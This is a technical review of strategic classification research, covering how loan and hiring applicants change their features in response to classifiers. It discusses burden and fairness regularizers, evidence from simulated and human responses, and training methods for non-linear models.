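Accuracy serves the system, but two equally accurate classifiers can impose very different costs on users. Suppose deserving users are at 0.5, undeserving users at −0.5, and the cost of moving is the squared distance. Every threshold between 0.92 and 1.91 gives perfect accuracy, but a deserving user's cost rises from about 0.18 at the low end to almost 2 at the high end, which is nearly all the benefit of approval.

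Levanon and Rosenfeld use the penalty term λR(f) in the SERM objective to steer training toward classifiers that are better for users. They offer three versions:

- **Expected utility.** R is minus the sum of users' payoffs over everyone in the training data.
- **Social burden.** R is the sum, over deserving users, of the least cost of reaching a positive score. It counts this cost even for users who would find the move too expensive to make.
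- **Recourse.** R adds up, over all users, s(−f(x)) · s(−f(Δ(x))), where s is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. The product is large only for someone whom the system refuses both before and after they respond.

Utility and recourse count undeserving users too, so a system can improve both by approving people it should refuse. The burden measure counts only deserving users, but a threshold low enough to approve everyone would also score well on it. In each case, λ sets how much accuracy the system gives up to improve the measure.

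On the credit data, Levanon and Rosenfeld trained a series of models with different values of λ and plotted accuracy against each measure. In all three curves, mild regularization greatly improves results for users with little or no loss of accuracy, and only stronger regularization lowers accuracy substantially. In his 2024 tutorial, Rosenfeld sums up the burden result by saying that the system can halve the burden without losing accuracy.

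This seems to contradict Milli and colleagues, who proved that greater accuracy under gaming brings a higher burden. Rosenfeld answers that their theorem holds only under a particular assumption about costs, which is that moves have a cost only if they take a person to features that make them more likely to deserve approval, and all other moves have no cost. Every classifier is then equivalent to a single threshold on that likelihood, so the system can keep out more undeserving users only by raising the threshold for everyone. Squared distance does not satisfy this assumption. With several features, the system can then also change which features it rewards, and some choices may burden deserving users less than others.

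The two results also involve different comparisons. Milli and colleagues compare a gaming-aware classifier with the best classifier for a world without gaming, while Levanon and Rosenfeld compare gaming-aware classifiers with each other. Both findings hold in the example above. An ordinary threshold of 0 places no burden on deserving users but accepts everyone. Perfectly accurate thresholds all impose a burden of at least 0.17, and that burden varies more than tenfold among them. Halving the burden may therefore still leave deserving users worse off than under a strategy-blind model.

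The regularizers also don't control how the burden is divided between groups. In a set of 301,536 credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Under their cost model, raising the threshold widens the gap between the two groups' burdens. Levanon and Rosenfeld's penalty adds up the burden over all deserving users, so it could fall while that gap persists. The penalty would narrow the gap in one case that Milli and colleagues analyze, where two groups have the same features but any change costs one group κ times as much as the other. The gap is then (κ − 1) times the lower-cost group's burden, so halving that burden halves the gap.

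In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) suggest another way to lower the burden. The system publishes a set of possible classifiers but keeps secret which one it will use, and cautious users move only if they can satisfy all of them. In a constructed example, publishing three classifiers separates groups that no single linear classifier could, while keeping the burden low.

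### Simulated users

The biggest weakness of the 2021 experiments is that the test users follow the response model that SERM assumes in training, apart from a lower temperature. SERM usually has the right cost function too. High accuracy shows that the training method can make use of correct assumptions about users, but it is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform with real applicants.

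The choice of simulated user can greatly affect the results. In the unknown-cost test, the classifier with the wrong estimate reached 74% accuracy, while Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's formula for exact best responders gives at most about 55% for the same setup. This is probably because smoothed users don't move as far, so a threshold that is too low reduces accuracy less.

The field has been slow to move beyond simulation. In 2024, Rosenfeld's tutorial listed evaluation "in the wild" and estimating costs among the open problems. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) still left evaluation on real people to future work, and Hikri and Rosenfeld again combine real data with simulated behavior.

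The limited evidence from human subjects is discouraging for the best-response model. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 people to advise a relative on a college application that an AI system would assess. They had 10 hours to divide among the features, and were told how much weight each feature carried and how much an hour's work would improve it. When the weights were similar, 21 of 27 people found the best allocation with two features, and 14 of 25 with four. When the weights were unequal, only 5 of 24 found it with two features and 1 of 24 with four. Most people put too little time into the most important feature. The task was hypothetical and took a few minutes, so people with a real loan at stake might do better. But real applicants rarely get such complete information.

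Ebrahimi and colleagues show that mistakes like these can help or hurt the system, which gains when undeserving users fall short of the threshold and loses when deserving users do.

In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on human responses from follow-up experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues. A classifier trained on rational best responses was 68.4% accurate on a hiring task and 71.9% on a medical one. A classifier trained on a model of biased behavior, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge probabilities, was 79.8% and 78.3% accurate. Lv and colleagues don't report how a strategy-blind model did on the same data, so it is unclear whether training on rational responses was any better there than ignoring gaming.

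## Reproduction, non-linear classifiers and later use

Kolkman, Athmer and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Strategic classification made practical*, reran Levanon and Rosenfeld's experiments with the same data and training settings and reproduced the original results. The original accuracies are therefore unlikely to be due to a lucky run or a reporting error. The journal ReScience C published the study in May 2022, and the team presented it at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, later that year.

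Kolkman and colleagues also ran a new test in which only some users responded to the classifier and the rest kept their original features. The linear models lost accuracy in proportion to the number of users who didn't respond. The recurrent network did well whatever the mix. They think these results limit the claims that the method is practical and flexible.

### Users who don't move

The one-feature bank example suggests why the linear models lost accuracy. The bank raises its threshold from 0 to 1.41 because it expects deserving applicants below the new threshold to move up to it. If a deserving applicant at 0.5 doesn't know the rule, or has no time to act on it, the bank wrongly refuses them. The bank still correctly refuses undeserving applicants who don't move.

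If applicants are spread evenly from −3 to 3, deserving applicants between 0 and 1.41 make up 24% of the total. Accuracy is then 100% if everyone responds, 88% if half do and 76% if nobody does, the same straight-line decline that Kolkman and colleagues found.

SERM could allow for a known mix of applicants who respond and applicants who don't by computing part of the loss on original features and part on predicted responses, but this would help only a limited amount. In this example, the best threshold is 1.41 when most applicants respond and 0 when most don't. When exactly half respond, every threshold between 0 and 1.41 gives 88% accuracy.

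It is less clear why the recurrent network avoided this problem, since its score is also linear in the features that firms can change. Perhaps it put most of its weight on firms' histories, which they can't change. Manipulation would then add little to a firm's score, so raising the threshold during training would bring little benefit. The original test set was also so small that a modest loss could have gone unnoticed.

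Non-linear models can also be gamed. In their 2025 workshop paper, Geary and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset for predicting financial distress. When trained without allowing for gaming, the network was 73.6% accurate if users left their features unchanged and 50.0% accurate if they changed them in response to the classifier. Training that anticipated these responses changed the figures to 62.5% and 54.3%. If the people who respond are a random share of applicants, the second network is more accurate only when that share exceeds about 72%.

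### What changes when the boundary bends

In *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, Benyamin Trachtenberg and Nir Rosenfeld study scores that are non-linear in the features people can change. They distinguish the published classifier from the effective one, which maps people's original features to the decision they get after responding to the published classifier.

With a straight boundary and Euclidean cost, the effective boundary is just the published one shifted by α, the furthest anyone will move. When the boundary is curved, people approach it from different directions and its shape changes too. If κ is the curvature of the published boundary at a smooth, well-behaved point, the effective curvature is

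κ_Δ = κ / (1 + ακ)

A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r if the approved people are inside it and −1/r if the refused people are. Let α = 2, and suppose a bank approves only people inside a circle of radius 1. Everyone within 2 units of the circle moves in, so the bank effectively approves everyone who started inside a circle of radius 3, and the curvature falls from 1 to 1/3. A refused circle of radius 3 shrinks to radius 1. A refused circle with a radius below 2 disappears, because everyone inside can get out.

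Some decision rules therefore become impossible. If people can move 2 units, no published classifier can approve only those who started inside a circle of radius 1, because approving even one point lets in everyone who started within 2 units of it. A large enough neural network can normally match almost any boundary, a property called universal approximation. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that neural networks lose this property when users respond.

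A small example shows how much accuracy can be lost this way. One deserving applicant is at 0, and two undeserving ones are at −0.1 and 0.1. Without gaming, a bank that approves only 0 makes no mistakes. If people can move 2 units, every point the deserving applicant can reach can also be reached by at least one of the undeserving ones. Every rule then gets at least one of the three wrong, so none is better than refusing everybody. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that this can happen in any number of dimensions. In the linear tests of 2021, SERM could in principle match the non-strategic benchmark, but with a non-linear model it may be impossible for any training method to do so.

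Users' responses could increase or reduce overfitting. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld measure a model class's complexity by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. They construct classes whose VC dimension falls from infinity to 0 once users respond. For most neural networks, a finite VC dimension can't fall, though it may rise. They found no class whose VC dimension rises from finite to infinite, and conjecture that there is none when the cost is a standard distance.

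They also calculated the best accuracy that any classifier could reach on synthetic samples from two bell curves. This is always 100% without gaming, because an unrestricted classifier can memorize every point, but gaming lowers it, especially when the groups overlap more or users can move further. The best non-linear classifier still clearly beats the best linear one when the data is hard to classify. These figures measure how well a classifier can fit points it has already seen, so they don't show how much accuracy a bank would lose on new applicants.

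### Training a non-linear network

In his 2024 tutorial, Rosenfeld described models that don't meet the response layer's conditions as "uncharted territory". He suggested borrowing from adversarial training, in which researchers alternate between altering the inputs and updating the model. Geary and colleagues developed a method for such models in 2026. They object that the 2021 method still needs convexity in the inputs. They also list it among approaches that use a formula for the best response, but it actually runs a solver for every user.

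Their method starts from the fact that a user who moves wants the cheapest route to approval:

minimize over z: c(x, z), subject to f(z) ≥ γ and c(x, z) < 2

Here z is the user's new position and γ is a small positive number that puts the user just past the boundary. This version needs no S-shaped function and no temperature. To solve it, Geary and colleagues attach a penalty to each condition:

c(x, z) − μ₁(f(z) − γ) + μ₂(c(x, z) − 2)

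The algorithm moves z in small steps that lower this total. Meanwhile it raises μ₁ while the user's score is too low and μ₂ while the cost is too high. At the end, any user who is still on the refused side or has spent 2 or more goes back to the starting point. (The 2026 paper prints a plus sign before μ₁, which would reward refusal. The 2025 version has the correct sign.)

In the earlier invented example with squared cost, an exact solution moves the applicants at −0.5 and −1.3 to just past 0, the second at a cost of about 1.69. The smoothed users in the 2021 method did not cross 0.

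Geary and colleagues compared their simulated users with users who only try to raise the raw score. Because of the final check, neither method can report a successful move that an exact best responder couldn't also make, so the method that finds more successful moves is more accurate. Geary and colleagues' method found more on all nine datasets with linear classifiers and on eight of nine with neural networks. For the linear classifier on Give Me Some Credit, it found that 24.9% of people could change their decision, while the raw-score method found 3.8%.

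They state that the method is guaranteed to find the best response if the score and the cost are both convex, but the guarantee requires a concave score. For example, the convex score f(z) = z² − 1 approves anyone at or above 1 or at or below −1. A user at 0.1 should move to 1, but a search that reaches −1 can get stuck there, because every small step away either raises the cost or loses approval. Linear scores are concave, but ordinary neural networks generally aren't.

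Geary and colleagues train with the total gradient, which includes both of the parts described earlier. They compute the second part, the effect of users responding differently, using the same principle as the 2021 solver.

Everyone who moves ends up with a score of γ, so an exact solution brings back the flat loss that Levanon and Rosenfeld warned about in 2022. If the loss depends only on the score, the two parts of the gradient cancel for these users, and only people who stay put contribute to training. The total gradient may still help, because using the direct part alone means treating people who have moved as if their positions were fixed. The bank that kept retraining made this mistake and got stuck at 0.71.

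Geary and colleagues tested four ways of training a network with two hidden layers. The table gives accuracy in percent after simulated users respond.

| Dataset | Strategy-blind | Direct part only, raw-score users | Direct part only, new simulated users | Total gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank customer churn | 80.8 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 85.5 |
| Credit card default | 81.6 | 81.3 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
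| Employee | 74.9 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 76.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 64.2 |
| Houses | 93.3 | 93.2 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| HR analytics | 78.8 | 80.3 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Mobile | 62.2 | 63.6 | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| Statlog | 71.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| Water quality | 60.1 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 62.3 |

The total gradient does best on six of the nine datasets, ties on one and trails on two. Geary and colleagues' claim that it "consistently" did better is too strong. Only three of its six leads (bank churn, Give Me Some Credit and houses) are large enough that the error margins don't overlap. On the mobile data, it is more than 21 points behind training that uses the same simulated users but only the direct part of the gradient. Because of that one result, the simpler method has the higher average, 76.5% against 75.7%. Strategy-blind training averages 73.8%.

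Geary and colleagues did not include the 2021 method among their baselines. Its response layer can't handle a network whose inputs users change directly, but they could have run it with a linear classifier on the same data. That would have shown how much accuracy the non-linear network adds.

### Code, later papers and deployment

Levanon and Rosenfeld released their code with the 2021 paper to encourage others to run experiments. Rosenfeld's tutorial also points to plato, a software package that implements the response layer.

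The tutorial ends with Rosenfeld's vision for the future, in which a practitioner uses a few lines of code to pick a standard model and specify what users want, know and can do. Rosenfeld calls a realistically practical, plug-and-play framework the field's "holy grail". This is a more modest view of the available tools than the 2021 paper's title suggests.

Later researchers have mostly kept the idea of differentiating through users' behavior but built their own methods for it. In *Strategic Classification with Graph Neural Networks*, Eilat, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2023) study classifiers that use links between people, such as those in a social network. One person's change can then affect the decision about someone else, which may help or hurt the system. The researchers propose a differentiable framework and test it on real network data.

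*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) moves further from the original problem, because its users can't change their features and decide only whether to apply for a job. Applicants who pass the screening classifier take a costly test that shows whether they are qualified. The firm publishes its precision for each group, which is the share of applicants passing the screen who are qualified. Being hired is worth 1, and people apply if their group's precision is at least the cost of the test. At a cost of 0.6, a group with a precision of 0.7 applies and a group with 0.5 does not.

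The firm can therefore discourage a group from applying by letting more of its unqualified members through the screen. Horowitz and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the choice of classifier can fully determine which groups apply. Their training method gives each person a weight of 1 for applying and 0 for not applying, then smooths the weights to make them differentiable. The method doesn't need to search over possible feature changes. They tested it on real data with simulated decisions about whether to apply.

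Rosenfeld's recent work also avoids the response layer. Hikri and Rosenfeld note in 2026 that differentiating through the best response can be challenging, and describe the strategic hinge loss from 2022 as a common choice in the standard setting. They found that loss intractable when the system publishes several possible classifiers, so they designed another. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, as well as Geary and colleagues, discuss the 2021 paper as earlier work but don't use its method. Only Kolkman and colleagues appear to have run the method.

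No bank, employer or university is publicly known to have used the method for real decisions. The closest link to industry is a 2025 workshop paper by Geary and colleagues, which the British bank NatWest Group funded. The funding shows that a lender is interested in the problem, but the paper's experiments used public data and simulated responses.

### Assumptions still to relax

The table goes through the thirteen assumptions in Rosenfeld's tutorial. Some already have a partial answer.

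| Assumption | Work on relaxing it |
| --- | --- |
| There are only two possible outcomes | The tutorial lists other kinds of label as an open question |
| Users always want a positive decision | Levanon and Rosenfeld's 2022 paper allows other aims, such as wanting a correct prediction |
| Costs are fixed, the same for everyone and known | Levanon and Rosenfeld let costs be adjustable or uncertain |
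| The classifier is public | Hikri and Rosenfeld have the system publish a set of classifiers |
| Changing features doesn't change the label | Causal models, which are as hard to learn as cause and effect in general |
| Changes are real, with no false reports | Zhang and Conitzer's model covers false reports |
| Users act only by changing features | Horowitz and colleagues let people decide whether to apply |
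| Users are rational | Jagadeesan and colleagues add noise; Lv and colleagues add psychological biases |
| Users respond independently | Eilat and colleagues study linked users |
| Nobody has manipulated the training data | Repeated retraining |
| The order of play is fixed | The tutorial calls this a crucial modeling choice |
| There is only one round | Repeated retraining |
| The system cares only about accuracy | Levanon and Rosenfeld add penalties for harm to users |

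Unmanipulated training data may be the hardest of these for a bank to obtain. A lender that already scores applicants has records from people who may have adjusted their features to suit the old rule, whereas SERM needs their original features. Rosenfeld notes that a system can instead learn by being deployed and retrained repeatedly, but that each deployment is then a social experiment on the people it classifies.

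Independence is also unrealistic for loans, jobs and school places, because these are limited and applicants compete for them. Whether improving an application is worthwhile then depends on what the applicants ranked just above and below do. The natural approach is to rank everyone and accept the top few, but the tutorial describes learning to do this as "exceedingly hard".
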